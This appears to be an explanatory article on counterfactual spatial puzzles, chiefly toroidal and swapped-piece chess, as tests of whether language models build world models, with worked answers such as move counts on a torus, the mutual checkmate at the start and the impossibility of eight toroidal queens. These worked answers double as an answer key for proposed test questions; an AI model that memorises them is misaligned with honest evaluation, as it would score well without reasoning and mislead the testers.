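# Counterfactual spatial puzzles as tests of whether language models model the world

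## What these puzzles are meant to show

Counterfactual spatial puzzles change one rule of a familiar setting, such as a chessboard, a street grid or a system of moving bodies, and ask what follows. In one example, the left edge of a chessboard joins its right edge, so a rook that slides off one side comes back on the other. Researchers use these puzzles to find out how language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, arrive at their answers. A model that works through the setting described should handle the new rule, while one that relies on what people usually write about chess should make mistakes, often in a predictable direction.

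A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To produce an answer, the software repeatedly picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first adjust the weights on trillions of words of text until the predictions are good, then train the network further on sample conversations and people's rankings of its answers. They train reasoning models, a more recent type, to write out long intermediate work before answering.

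Training a model to predict the next token does not settle what the network learns to compute in order to do so. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a "redescription fallacy", in which people conclude from this training goal that predicting tokens is all the system does.

### World models and pattern completion

A world model is an internal representation of a setting's states and rules that a system uses to work out what follows from a change. In chess the states are the arrangements of pieces, and the rules fix which arrangement may follow which. Pattern completion is answering by continuing patterns common in the training data, without working through the setting described. (The term "world model" has another use. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) keeps it for systems that model the physical world from every kind of sensory data.)

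Andreas's *Language Models as World Models* illustrates the contrast with a children's story borrowed from older AI research. Janet and Penny are shopping for presents for Jack. Janet wants to buy him a top, and Penny objects that he already has one. Anyone who keeps track of who owns what knows that the story now involves two tops, the one Jack has and the one Janet might buy, and this limits how the story can sensibly continue. A system that doesn't keep track of this could still produce a next sentence in the right style.

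World models also differ in the range of questions they can be used to answer. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a scale that Andreas proposed, with the solar system as the example. A look-up table covers only the questions stored in it. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving parts, also shows where the planets will be on a later date. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Puzzles with altered rules require something close to the simulator, because the answer is not in any record of how things usually go.

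Researchers disagree about how far up this scale language models reach. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who holds that text is a projection of the world and that a network trained to predict it learns a usable representation of that world. The computer scientists Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun instead attribute the models' success to approximate retrieval from a vast memory. In 2025, Mitchell wrote that she knew of little evidence for detailed, simulator-like models.

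Fluent answers to familiar questions don't show which view is right, because both would lead us to expect them. Mitchell gives the example of an image-recognition network trained to spot malignant skin lesions. It did well on photographs similar to its training photographs, but it had learned to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of malignancy, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions more often included one. The problem is greater with language models because their training text covers so much. It may include the test questions themselves or close variants, which researchers call contamination. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not plain look-up tables, since they produce text found nowhere in their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. They take more seriously the sceptical position that the models succeed on cases close to their training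 examples and fail unpredictably on cases less like them. Testing that position requires cases unlike the training examples.

### Right answers, representation and use

Arguments about world models often conflate three claims: that a model gives right answers, that it represents the state of the setting, and that it uses that representation to answer. The first claim does not imply the second. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points out that anyone could write a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe board position from a table of move sequences, and that it would be odd to credit that program with a model of the game.

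Their own definition looks inside the network. Split its computation into two stages, f₁ from the input to some internal activations (the numbers computed along the way) and f₂ from those activations to the output. Let α be the process that turns a state of the world w into input, and let φ(w) be a simplified description of that state, such as which piece stands on which square. The network contains a world model if some simple function g recovers the description from the activations:

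g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

The function g has to be simple, because a complicated one could compute the description itself. Li and colleagues add that no equally simple function should be able to read the description directly from the input or the output, or the finding would be trivial. Even then, the third claim remains unsettled, because a network might represent the board in one part of its activations and compute its moves from another. Researchers therefore alter the representation and check whether the output changes to match. This definition is weaker than the one given above because Li and colleagues deliberately leave out any ability to simulate the results of actions.

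In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) show that a language model can form a representation of a grid and still fail to use it. They call such a representation "inert". They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a small grid and gave models a long list of these words, produced by stepping at random from one square to a neighbouring one. In four models whose activations they could inspect, words from neighbouring squares came to have similar activations, so the geometry of the activations mirrored the grid. The researchers then added worked examples of a rule, such as "two squares down", and asked the models to apply it to a new case. On a four-by-four grid, the models got about 40 per cent right. For the rule "one square down", picking at random among the neighbours seen in the list would have scored about 33 per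 cent. Some of the models passed 75 per cent when the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, so they did not fail solely because they had trouble learning the rule.

They also tested 2025 reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. These did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the layout was stated, the two Gemini models were almost always right. Applying a described layout is easier than extracting one from experience, so success at the first is little evidence of the ability to do the second. This matters for puzzles with altered rules because most of them state the alteration in the prompt.

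### The inference from a changed rule

The default condition is the familiar version of a task, and the counterfactual condition is the same task with a rule or assumption changed. The default-counterfactual gap is the difference in score between them. Researchers made this comparison into a formal test in 2023, using tasks that included chess and compass directions.

The test starts with a task that a model does well in the default condition. The tester changes one rule and states the change in the prompt, but keeps the reasoning procedure the same. On the board with joined edges, finding a rook's moves still means going square by square until something blocks the way, and only the meaning of "next square" at the edge changes. A model that follows this procedure using the stated rule should score about as well as before, while one that reproduces familiar answers should fail wherever the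 old and stated rules give different answers, known as prior conflict.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and the new rule changes the right answer to 60 of them. A system that only repeated the old answers would score 100 in the default condition and 40 in the counterfactual one, and all 60 errors would be answers that were correct under the old rule. A system that applied the new rule but sometimes slipped would make errors both on those 60 questions and on the other 40. The kind of error can therefore be better evidence of what the system is doing than the size of the gap between the scores. The choice of questions also matters, because if the new rule changed only ten answers, the system that repeated the old ones would score 90 and appear to pass.

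A fall in score justifies the conclusion that the default score overstated the model's general ability, because part of that score depended on familiarity. Blaming the fall on pattern completion requires three assumptions. The first is that the changed task is no harder in itself, which is often false. Joining the edges of a chessboard, for example, gives a rook longer paths and a king more attackers, so a careful human would make more mistakes too. The second is that the model took in the new rule, which testers examine with a comprehension check, an easy question whose answer depends on that rule. The third is that nothing else in the test setup, such as a limit on answer length, caused the errors.

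Even so, a drop in performance does not show that a language model lacks any world model. A pocket chess computer keeps a perfect record of the board but would still fail if the board's edges were joined, because its rules are fixed in its program. A network could likewise have a sound model of ordinary chess that no prompt can change. Li and colleagues allow for "local" world models, which work for only part of the input range, and think many networks may combine a world model with miscellaneous rules of thumb. Such a mixture would likely produce a partial drop.

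Passing the test rules out simple recall of the default answers, provided that enough of the correct answers differ from the defaults and the altered version was not in the training data. It supports the claim that the model can answer correctly in an unfamiliar setting, which is much stronger evidence than correct answers in a familiar one. It does not show whether the model represented the position internally. A reasoning model may write out the position after every move and refer back to its own text, so that much of the representation is in the text and little is in the activations. This makes no difference for many practical purposes, but it matters for claims about internal representation.

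### The chess needed to follow the tests

A chessboard has eight columns, lettered a to h from White's left, and eight rows, numbered 1 to 8 from White's side, so each square has a name, such as e4. A rook moves any distance along a row or column, a bishop moves any distance along a diagonal, and a queen can do either. All three must stop at the first piece in their path, which they can capture if it is the opponent's. A king moves one square in any direction. A knight moves two squares along a row or column and one to the side, jumping over any pieces in between. A pawn moves one square forward, or two from its starting square, and captures one square diagonally forward. When it reaches the far row, it becomes another piece, usually a queen.

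A king under attack is in check, and its player must end the attack on the next move. If no move does so, the position is checkmate and the game is over. A legal move follows the rules for the piece and does not leave the player's own king in check. In tests of language models, an answer with no readable move commonly counts as illegal too, as in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026).

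Players record a game as a list of moves. "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" means that both sides advanced a pawn and White then moved a knight to f3. Such a list gives the changes and leaves the reader to work out the position. The code known as FEN gives the position itself, row by row from the top, with capital letters for White's pieces and numbers for runs of empty squares. The starting position is:

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`

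The side to move comes after the board, followed by the remaining rights to castle (a joint move of king and rook), any square open to a special pawn capture, and two move counters. A chess engine is a program that searches ahead from a position and evaluates it, usually in pawns, so +1 means White's advantage is worth about one pawn. *LLM CHESS* (2025) notes that the engine Stockfish needs only the current board for this, not the game's history.

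### From "board vision" to Marcus's argument

People were using chess to look for world models in chatbots within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In December 2022 one user gave ChatGPT the names of two famous players, Garry Kasparov and Hikaru Nakamura, and a first move for each side, then let it continue the game record. The opening was normal. On move 10 Black put a bishop on g4, where a white pawn could take it, and for several moves neither side responded. On move 14 Black illegally advanced the f7 pawn, which had been shielding the black king from a white bishop on c4. The user said ChatGPT lacked "board vision", the ability to picture the state of things and how an action would change it, and judged that it had no picture of the world behind its words.

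Others soon found that ChatGPT's ability to play legal chess depended heavily on the prompt. In the discussion of *Sydney can play chess and kind of keep track of the board*, an informal post about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, one player described having ChatGPT restate the whole game record before each move, which produced a 28-move game with no illegal moves. The post suggested that Bing's model kept an approximate and rather messy record of the position. A later tester sent ChatGPT the full record at every turn and got legal play for 20 to 30 moves, even after a deliberately bizarre opening that no memorised game would cover. The same version could not find a legal move by move 8 in ordinary conversation.

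Slatton (2023) reported in September that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues text instead of chatting, played chess at an Elo rating of about 1800, the level of a good club player, and never attempted an illegal move. GPT-4, the stronger chat model, had failed badly in Slatton's earlier trials. Slatton used a method close to the one Carlini describes, giving the model a printed record of the game so far and asking for the next word.

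These replies weaken the first verdict considerably. The failure showed only what the model did under one prompt, and it did better under another. But the replies do not establish that it models the game completely. When one player marched the white king up the board, the 1800-rated model copied the march move for move and was checkmated on move 9, although all its moves were legal.

In mid-2025 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, made the general sceptical case in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*. He wants systems to have persistent, stable representations of things and their properties, and to update them when the world changes. Conventional software has these by design. Alan Turing's chess program of 1949 already kept a board and updated it after every move. Marcus argues that nobody can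 point to such a structure in a language model, and that chess shows the consequences. Statistics are enough for the opening because so many recorded games begin alike, but by the middle of the game there are billions of possible positions, so the model can no longer rely on memory and makes illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but tried to make that move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher, whom Marcus cites, got OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to play illegal moves after four moves in one game and six in another.

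The queen example is the most useful part of this because it shows that a model can state a rule and still break it. A test that only asks the model to state the rule would miss the problem. The general conclusion is harder to support. The activations could represent something even if nobody can point to an explicit database, and Marcus accepts one apparent exception, a network trained on the board game Othello. The illegal moves show that the chat and reasoning models of 2025 were unreliable at chess, but not that language models in general can't play legally, since an older model had done so in 2023.

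Marcus also tried a small change of setting, playing tic-tac-toe against the model Grok 3 with the letters y and z in place of X and O. Grok 3 lost in four moves and kept playing after the game was over. Marcus reports no games with the usual letters for comparison, so we can't tell whether the new letters contributed to the loss or Grok 3 was simply bad at tic-tac-toe.

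## Chess on a toroidal board, worked through

A toroidal board is a chessboard whose left edge joins its right edge and whose top edge joins its bottom edge. Rolling the board into a tube and bending the tube until its ends meet produces a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, so the 64 squares have no outer edge. On a cylinder board, which is just the tube, only the left and right edges join.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an evaluation of a language model on toroidal or cylinder chess. The game is still a good example of a puzzle with a changed rule, because we can work out the right answers with a few lines of arithmetic and predict the likely wrong ones from ordinary chess.

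### Moves as arithmetic

Files a to h become the numbers 0 to 7, and so do ranks 1 to 8, so a1 is (0, 0), e1 is (4, 0) and h8 is (7, 7). Arithmetic modulo 8 keeps only the remainder after division by 8, so 7 + 1 = 0 and 0 − 1 = 7. One step to the right of h4 is therefore a4, and one step up from e8 is e1. Simple questions, such as where these two steps land, can serve as comprehension checks.

From a square (x, y), with both coordinates taken modulo 8, the pieces move as follows:

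- a rook goes to (x + k, y) or (x, y + k), for k from 1 to 7
- a bishop goes to (x + k, y + k) or (x + k, y − k), for k from 1 to 7
- a knight goes to (x ± 1, y ± 2) or (x ± 2, y ± 1)
- a king goes to any of the eight squares that differ from (x, y) by at most 1 in each coordinate

A queen can move like a rook or a bishop, and blocking works as usual. On a cylindrical board, only the file number wraps around, and the rank must stay between 0 and 7.

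*New bounds on the number of n-queens configurations* (2017) defines a toroidal diagonal as all the squares for which x + y, or x − y, has the same value modulo the board's width. On an eight-by-eight board, every such diagonal has eight squares, one on each file and one on each rank, whereas diagonals on an ordinary board have from one to eight squares.

A toroidal board has no far row where pawns could promote to another piece, so inventors of toroidal games have had to make up their own pawn rules. The four questions below use pawns only as obstacles.

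### Counting moves on an empty board

On an empty ordinary board, a bishop on a1 can move only along the diagonal from b2 to h8, so it can reach 7 squares in one move. On the torus, it can also leave across the bottom edge. One step right and one step down from a1 is b8, and the same line continues through c7, d6, e5, f4, g3 and h2 before it returns to a1. This line also has 7 squares, but both lines pass through e5, four steps from a1 along either of them, so the bishop can reach 13 different squares, not 14.

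The two wrong answers have different causes. Pattern completion would produce 7, the answer for ordinary chess. A model that answers 14 has followed the bishop over the edge correctly but counted e5 twice, a mistake a careful person might also make. A test that marks both answers only as "wrong" doesn't distinguish between these errors.

A queen on the torus reaches 27 squares, 14 as a rook and 13 as a bishop, wherever it stands. Here are the counts for all the pieces on an empty board:

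| Piece | Ordinary board, from a1 | Ordinary board, from d4 | Cylinder, from a1 | Torus, from any square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Bishop | 7 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Queen | 21 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Knight | 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| King | 3 | 8 | 5 | 8 |

A piece on a toroidal board has as many moves from any square as it would from a central square of an ordinary board. Asking how many moves a queen has from d4 is therefore useless as a test, because the answer is 27 on both boards. So is asking about a rook on any square of an empty board. A bishop or queen on a1 does have more moves on the torus. But the correct answers, 13 for the bishop and 27 for the queen, are also the well-known maximums on an ordinary board, so a model might give them without tracing any path.

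The bishop question also doesn't distinguish a torus from a cylinder. On an empty cylindrical board, a bishop reaches every square of its two wrapped diagonals without crossing the top or bottom edge, so it reaches the same 13 squares as on a torus. A model that missed the half of the changed rule that joins the top and bottom edges would still pass.

Adding two pawns makes a better question. A white rook is on a1, white pawns are on a2 and b1, and the rest of the board is empty. On an ordinary board the rook cannot move. On a cylinder it can move left from a1 to h1 and on as far as c1, which gives it 6 squares. On a torus it can also move down from a1 to a8 and on as far as a3, for a total of 12. An answer of 0, 6 or 12 shows which board the model was using.

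The table can also be used to control for difficulty. A bishop on d4 of an ordinary board can move to 13 squares, the same number as a bishop on a1 of the torus. If a model lists the first set correctly but not the second, the length of the list does not explain the error.

The prompt needs to specify whether a rook may travel all the way along an empty rank and return to its starting square after eight steps. Some composers of cylinder chess problems count this as a legal move, called a null move, which would raise the rook's total from 14 to 15. Karl Fischer's rules in *Torus Chess* forbid it.

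### The usual starting position

A simple test question is how many legal moves White has from the usual starting position. On an ordinary board the answer is 20, with sixteen pawn moves and four knight moves. It is still 20 on a cylinder, because joining the sides only brings White's own pieces next to one another, so the cylinder version can't show whether a model has accounted for the changed board.

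On the torus, rank 8 lies directly behind rank 1, so the two armies start back to back. The white king on e1 is next to d8, e8 and f8. Black's queen on d8 and bishop on f8 both attack it diagonally. Black's knight on g8 attacks it too, since e1 is two files left and one rank up from g8. The black king on e8 is also next to the white king, which the rules of chess never allow.

White is in checkmate. White's own pieces fill the other five squares around the king, and if the king captured on d8 or f8, it would still be next to the black king. No other white piece can end the attack, because it could capture only one of the three attackers and there is nowhere to block any of them. The same argument applies to Black with the colours reversed, so both sides are in checkmate before the game begins.

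That verdict depends on the convention that a game of chess ends before anyone takes a king. If the rules let players capture kings, the side to move wins at once. White could take the king on e8 with the queen, the f1 bishop, the g1 knight or its own king.

The question "Who wins from the starting position?" therefore has two defensible answers: White has already lost, or White wins on the first move. A respondent might also reject the position as illegal, as Jianying Ji does in *Spacious Torus Chess* (2001), published on the Chess Variant Pages, a website that collects the rules of unorthodox chess games. A marker with only one of these answers in the key would fail a model that had analysed the position correctly and given another.

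A safer question is "Which black pieces attack e1?" The answer does not depend on what happens to captured kings, and it includes the knight on g8, which is easy to overlook. "Is White in check?" is also safe, but a guess would be right half the time.

### Eight queens

The goal of the eight queens puzzle is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The chess composer Max Bezzel posed it in 1848. According to *Closing the gap and settling the problem of queens* (2026), the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss at first found only 72 of its 92 solutions on an ordinary board. The puzzle has no solutions on a toroidal board.

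Suppose eight queens stand on the torus and none attacks another. Each is on a different file, so their file numbers are 0 to 7 in some order and add up to 28. Their rank numbers add up to 28 for the same reason. The files and ranks together therefore add up to 56, which is 0 modulo 8. But each queen must also be on a different diagonal of the kind where file plus rank is constant modulo 8, so the eight values of file plus rank are 0 to 7 in some order, modulo 8. These add up to 28, which is 4 modulo 8. The total cannot be both 0 and 4 modulo 8, so no such arrangement exists.

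A model that relied on familiar answers would offer one of the 92 ordinary solutions. One common solution has queens on a1, b5, c8, d6, e3, f7, g2 and h4. On the torus, the queen on a1 attacks d6 by crossing the bottom edge to b8 and continuing through c7. With files and ranks numbered from 0, their sum is 0 for a1 and 8 for d6, which are equal modulo 8. The proof covers every arrangement, so each of the other 91 solutions must also contain a clash of this kind.

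The prompt "Place eight queens on a toroidal board so that none attacks another" implies that a solution exists, so a model might produce an arrangement mainly because it was asked for one. Adding "or show that this is impossible" rules out that explanation.

In 1918 the mathematician George Pólya showed that n queens fit on an n-by-n torus exactly when n is divisible by neither 2 nor 3. The adding argument rules out every even n, and a similar argument using the squares of the coordinates rules out multiples of 3. For every other n, placing the queen on file x at rank 2x modulo n gives a solution. *Fun with Latin Squares* (2021) uses this construction in another form.

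A five-by-five board would be a poor choice for a test because joining its edges doesn't change the set of solutions. The ordinary board has 10 solutions. The toroidal board also has 10, since moving up either two or three ranks per file works, and each pattern can start on any of the five ranks. *The n-queens problem* (2021) points out that every toroidal solution is also an ordinary one, so the two sets are identical.

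A tester who worries that a model may have read Pólya's theorem can ask for the largest number of queens that fit on the eight-by-eight torus, which is six. *Minimal number of points on a grid forming line segments* (2016) credits Paul Monsky with proving that n − 2 queens always fit. One arrangement of six queens is a1, b3, c5, d7, e2 and h4.

Seven is impossible, and *Torus Queen Independence* (2024) proves more generally that n − 1 queens cannot fit on a board whose width n is a multiple of four. On a board of width eight, seven queens would leave one file and one rank empty. Sliding the whole arrangement around a torus doesn't change which queens attack each other, so we can place the empty file and the empty rank at number 0. The seven occupied file numbers then add up to 28, and so do the seven rank numbers. If x is a queen's file and y is its rank, the seven values of x + y therefore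 add up to 0 modulo 8. All eight possible values add up to 4 modulo 8, so the unused value must be 4. By the same reasoning, the unused value of x − y is also 4.

Now square everything and work modulo 16, which is safe because adding 8 to a number changes its square by a multiple of 16. The squares of 0 to 7 add up to 140, which is 12 modulo 16. Leaving out 0² or 4² makes no difference modulo 16, so the squares of x, of y, of x + y and of x − y each add up to 12. But for every queen

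(x + y)² + (x − y)² = 2x² + 2y²

Summed over the seven queens, the left side is 12 + 12 = 24, which is 8 modulo 16, but the right side is 24 + 24 = 48, which is 0 modulo 16, a contradiction.

### Mating a lone king

On a torus, neither a king and queen nor a king and rook can force checkmate against a lone king, though both can on an ordinary board. Leslie-Hurd reports in *King & Rook vs King* that on the ordinary board the side with the rook wins from all 175,168 legal positions in which it is to move, in at most 16 moves. Beginners learn both endings early, so a model that answered from familiar text would call them easy wins on the torus too.

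Leslie-Hurd gives a short counting argument for the rook. A lone king on a torus always has eight neighbouring squares, and a king and rook together can control at most six of them.

In a textbook checkmate, the black king is on e1, the white queen on e2 and the white king on e3. The queen covers d1, f1, d2 and f2, and the white king protects the queen from capture, so Black has no legal move on an ordinary board. On a torus, e1 also borders d8, e8 and f8. The queen covers e8 along the file through the black king, but it does not cover d8 or f8, so the black king can escape to either square.

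A queen next to the black king, whether beside it or diagonally from it, always leaves two of the king's neighbouring squares uncovered. The white king cannot cover them because it has to stay on the far side of the queen to protect her, so none of these positions is mate. A queen giving check from further away covers at most four of the black king's eight neighbouring squares, and the white king covers at most three, because two kings can't stand next to each other. At least one square is always free, so a king and queen have no mating position anywhere on the torus, even if the defender cooperates.

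Two rooks and a king can checkmate a king on a toroidal board. Suppose the black king is on e4, the white king is on e2, and the white rooks are on a4 and h5. The rook on a4 gives check and covers d4 and f4. The rook on h5 covers d5, e5 and f5, and the white king covers d3, e3 and f3. The mate doesn't rely on an edge, so it is still mate when the edges are joined.

The existence of a mate does not prove that White can force one. In *TorusChess10x10*, a forum post about a program for a ten-by-ten toroidal game, Brierley (2007) says that two rooks and a king can force mate but one rook and a king cannot. Brierley gives no proof, and asks readers what the weakest set of pieces is that can force mate. According to accounts of the eight-by-eight game, two rooks and a king can force mate there too.

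The method most players would try first fails on the torus. In the "ladder" mate, two rooks drive the king to the edge without any help, one holding rank 7 while the other gives check along rank 8. On the torus, a king on e8 can escape by stepping onto rank 1. If a model's answer is that two rooks win but its explanation describes the ladder, the answer is right but the reasoning only works on an ordinary board, so graders need to mark both.

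### What is already in print

Chess players already know all of this, and much of it has been on public web pages for decades. The Chess Variant Pages' *Cylindrical Chess* traces the cylinder game back to at least the early nineteenth century. *Gadsden's Toroidal Chess* (Gadsden and Bodlaender, 1996) gives rules for a toroidal game that Richard Gadsden and a friend had played at school. *На цилиндре и на торе* ("On the cylinder and on the torus"; Gik, 2011) is a chess column on the subject from the Russian popular science magazine *Kvant*. Any of these pages could be in a model's training data.

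This matters most for the starting position. Ji's page says that the kings begin in mutual check. The Chess Variant Pages' *Torus Chess (The Shape of Space)* also says this and explains that it happens because the top and bottom edges join. A correct answer alone doesn't show whether a model worked out the mutual check or remembered it from one of these pages. Neither page lists the pieces that give check, so naming the knight on g8 is somewhat better evidence that the model worked through the position. The queens result could also be remembered, because Pólya's theorem is more than a century old and blog posts such as *Queens on a donut* (2021) explain the toroidal puzzle to general readers.

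Published rules cause a second problem, because they disagree. The inventors all had to get round the starting position, and each did so differently:

- Jeffrey Weeks, who proposed a version for teaching the geometry of the torus, rearranged the pieces so that only pawns are under attack at the start. His pawns step one square in any of four directions and never promote.
- Fischer also found a new arrangement, but kept promotion on the usual rows. He had learned the game in 1969 from a Methodist minister, who avoided the problem by playing ten ordinary moves before joining the edges.
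- Gadsden added a second set of pawns, and let the pieces cross the top and bottom edges while the pawns only move forward.
- Ji allowed a piece to move or capture only if the next square beyond is empty, which blocks the opening checks.

A prompt that says only "toroidal chess" could mean any of these games. An answer that is right for Weeks's version may be wrong for Fischer's, and the marker couldn't tell which version the model had used. The prompt therefore has to state the rules, even if the model could probably recite some of them.

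Even the inventors of these games find them difficult. Gadsden wrote that "I've regularly put someone into check and not realised", and Fischer says that playing on a flat board as if it were a torus takes extra visualisation. Since people who understand the rule can still miss checks, a model that misses some is not necessarily reproducing ordinary chess from memory. A fair test would compare its errors with those of human players given the same time and rules.

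### Boards that nobody has described

A tester can reduce the risk of recall by changing details that the published pages leave alone. The board's width and height are the easiest to vary, and small changes can have large effects. Removing one rank from the torus leaves eight files and seven ranks. A bishop moving up and to the right then returns to its starting square only after 56 steps, the smallest number divisible by both 8 and 7, and visits every square on the way, including those of the other colour. On an empty board it can therefore reach all 55 other squares, compared with 13 on the eight-by-eight torus. A model that remembered 13, or assumed that bishops never change colour, would give a number that is far too low.

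The board could also be a Klein bottle, in which one pair of edges joins as on the torus and the other pair joins in reverse. If a piece leaving the top of the board on file x comes back at the bottom on file 7 − x, then one step up from d8 is e1, and one step up from e8 is d1.

In the usual starting position on this board, the white king is again in checkmate, but different pieces attack it. The black queen on d8 is now directly behind it, the bishop on c8 attacks it diagonally, and the knight on b8 attacks it with its usual jump. On the plain torus, the attackers were on d8, f8 and g8. A model that had memorized only that both kings start in check would be right on both boards, but one that had memorized the plain torus's list of attackers would be wrong on this one. *Non-orientable Nurikabe* (2025) moves a Japanese grid puzzle onto Möbius strips and Klein bottles, so twisted boards do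 appear in print, but that paper is unlikely to contain an answer about chess pieces.

The most thorough protection is to generate positions. A short program can scatter pieces over a board of random size, join the edges at random with or without a twist, and compute every legal move. It can also compute the answer for an ordinary board of the same size and keep only positions in which the two differ, so that repeating the familiar answer never scores. Epoch AI, a research group that runs a benchmark of ordinary chess puzzles, says that it can generate harder ones as models improve, and the same would be possible here. (A model with access to a programming tool could write such a program itself, so the test setup has to say whether tools are available.)

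Random boards protect against memorized answers, though a model's training data may still include the general method. The model might take from a mathematics paper the rule that a toroidal diagonal is a set of squares with constant x + y, and apply it to a board size that no source mentions. That would count as successfully working through an unfamiliar setting, even if the model did not invent the arithmetic.

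### The nearest published tests

Several evaluations of language models use grids, but the grids generally don't wrap around. In *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025), a move that would leave the grid has no effect. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) uses flat mazes and leaves more unusual geometries to future work.

*Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful of these studies for anyone planning a toroidal test, although its grids do not wrap at the edges. It gave six language models a grid of about 250 cells, explicit rules and a list of events, and asked for the complete resulting grid. The models could reason at length but had no tools. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, got 95 per cent of the grids exactly right after one event and 13 per cent after 64. In one family of tasks, pieces slide along a line until something stops them, much as rooks do.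 GPT-5.6 Sol got 41 of the 96 grids in that family right when there were between 8 and 64 events.

So a model can lose track of a grid with ordinary edges if enough happens on it. In a 30-move toroidal game, this problem would mix with any difficulty over the joined edges, and a tester could not separate the two from the final score. Questions about a single position, like the four above, avoid this. A tester who wants whole games needs to run the same number of moves on an ordinary board for comparison. Models newer than these six may keep track for longer.

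The closest evidence on wrap-around boards comes from small networks that are not language models. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on the Game of Life. In this game, cells on a grid switch on or off depending on how many of their eight neighbours are on. The grid was an eight-by-eight torus, like the chessboard here. Each network saw eight successive grids and had to predict every cell of the next eight correctly.

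The networks read each grid as a line of 64 tokens, row by row. One version labelled each token only by its place in that line, a method common in language models. It got 39.1 per cent of the sequences exactly right, and 95 per cent of its errors fell on the 28 cells around the border. Guo and Liu attribute this to how the line represents neighbouring cells. A cell's right-hand neighbour is usually the next token, but at the end of a row it is the first cell of the same row, seven tokens back. When they labelled the tokens by row and column instead and changed nothing else, the network got every sequence right.

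So transformers can learn to handle wrapped edges. Guo and Liu's standard version, which learned its own label for each position, also mastered the Game of Life. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) cites another small transformer, LifeGPT, which trained on 10,000 toroidal boards and then perfectly predicted the next state of 109 out of 110 new ones. But these networks all trained on wrapped grids, whereas a language model has to apply a rule stated in one sentence of the prompt and set aside what it has learned about ordinary boards.

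The border errors matter for interpreting a chess test because they suggest an explanation for mistakes other than pattern completion. If a language model reads a toroidal position in FEN, the row-by-row code for chess positions, and makes most of its mistakes where pieces cross an edge, it might be falling back on ordinary chess, or it might be having trouble finding the right neighbour in a long line of text. A model that falls back on ordinary chess will leave out the squares beyond the edge and stop the rook at h4, while one that misreads the layout may continue the rook from h4 to a3, because FEN lists ranks from the top and a3 is the next square in the text. Presenting the same position both as a list of pieces with their coordinates and in FEN would help to tell the two causes apart.

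## Swapped chess pieces and rotated compasses

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023; final text published June 2024) made altered rules a systematic test of language models. Its chess task kept the ordinary board but swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops. The study made similar changes to ten other tasks, and four leading models of the time nearly always scored lower on the changed version.

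### Tasks, inputs and worlds

The study describes every question with a task f, an input x and a world w. Adding two numbers is a task, 27 and 62 are an input, and the use of base 10 belongs to the world. The right answer depends on all three, written f_w(x). In base 10 the sum is 89, and in base 9, which has no digit 9, it is 100. (Wu and colleagues call w a "world model", but they mean the conditions of the task, not anything inside the language model.)

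The default world is the set of conditions that hold in most examples of a task in ordinary text, and a counterfactual world changes some of them. Wu and colleagues did not limit themselves to new worlds. Base 9 was already known, and the swapped chess pieces are one of the starting positions of Chess960, a variant in which players shuffle the back row before the game.

They write the model's answer as

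h(f, w, x) = argmax_y P(y | prompt(f, x), prompt(w))

which means the answer y to which the model gives the highest probability after reading one piece of text about the task and input and another about the world. The score is the share of inputs for which h(f, w, x) equals f_w(x). The testers measure it once under the default w and once under a changed w, and the difference is the default-counterfactual gap. If the questions are about equally hard in both worlds, Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, meaning that the model's method fits the familiar version too closely to carry over to another.

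Most tests of machine learning keep w fixed and use new inputs, which leaves them open to contamination. Changing w partly avoids this, because a model that has seen the question may have seen it only with the default answer.

The comprehension check is a second, easier task. It uses the same description of the changed world, with an input whose correct answer differs between that world and the default one. For base 9, the testers asked which number comes after a given one. The number after 18 is 20 in base 9 and 19 in base 10.

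Three of the eleven tasks are spatial. The others are addition in different bases, running programs and writing them in a version of Python that counts from 1 instead of 0, finding the subject and verb in reordered English sentences, logic with false premises, chords on retuned guitars and ukuleles, melodies in unusual keys, and the card game SET.

The models, all now long out of date, were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. Each answered once with a plain prompt and once with "Let's think step by step" added, which gets a model to write out its working.

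### The three spatial tasks

In the chess task, the model had to decide whether an opening of four single moves, two by each side, was legal. In the changed version, the knights and bishops swapped starting squares on both sides.

The common first move 1. Nf3 is legal on the usual board, where a knight starts on g1. It is illegal after the swap, because the knights start on c1 and f1 and neither can reach f3. The move 1. Ng3 is illegal on the usual board but legal after the swap, because the knight on f1 can reach g3. No first move by a white knight is legal in both versions. The knights can go to a3, c3, f3 and h3 from their usual squares, and to b3, d3, e3 and g3 from the swapped ones.

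Wu and colleagues generated 400 openings, half of them legal only in the usual set-up and half only in the swapped one, so a model that guessed would score about 50 per cent. For the comprehension check, they asked where the knights and bishops start.

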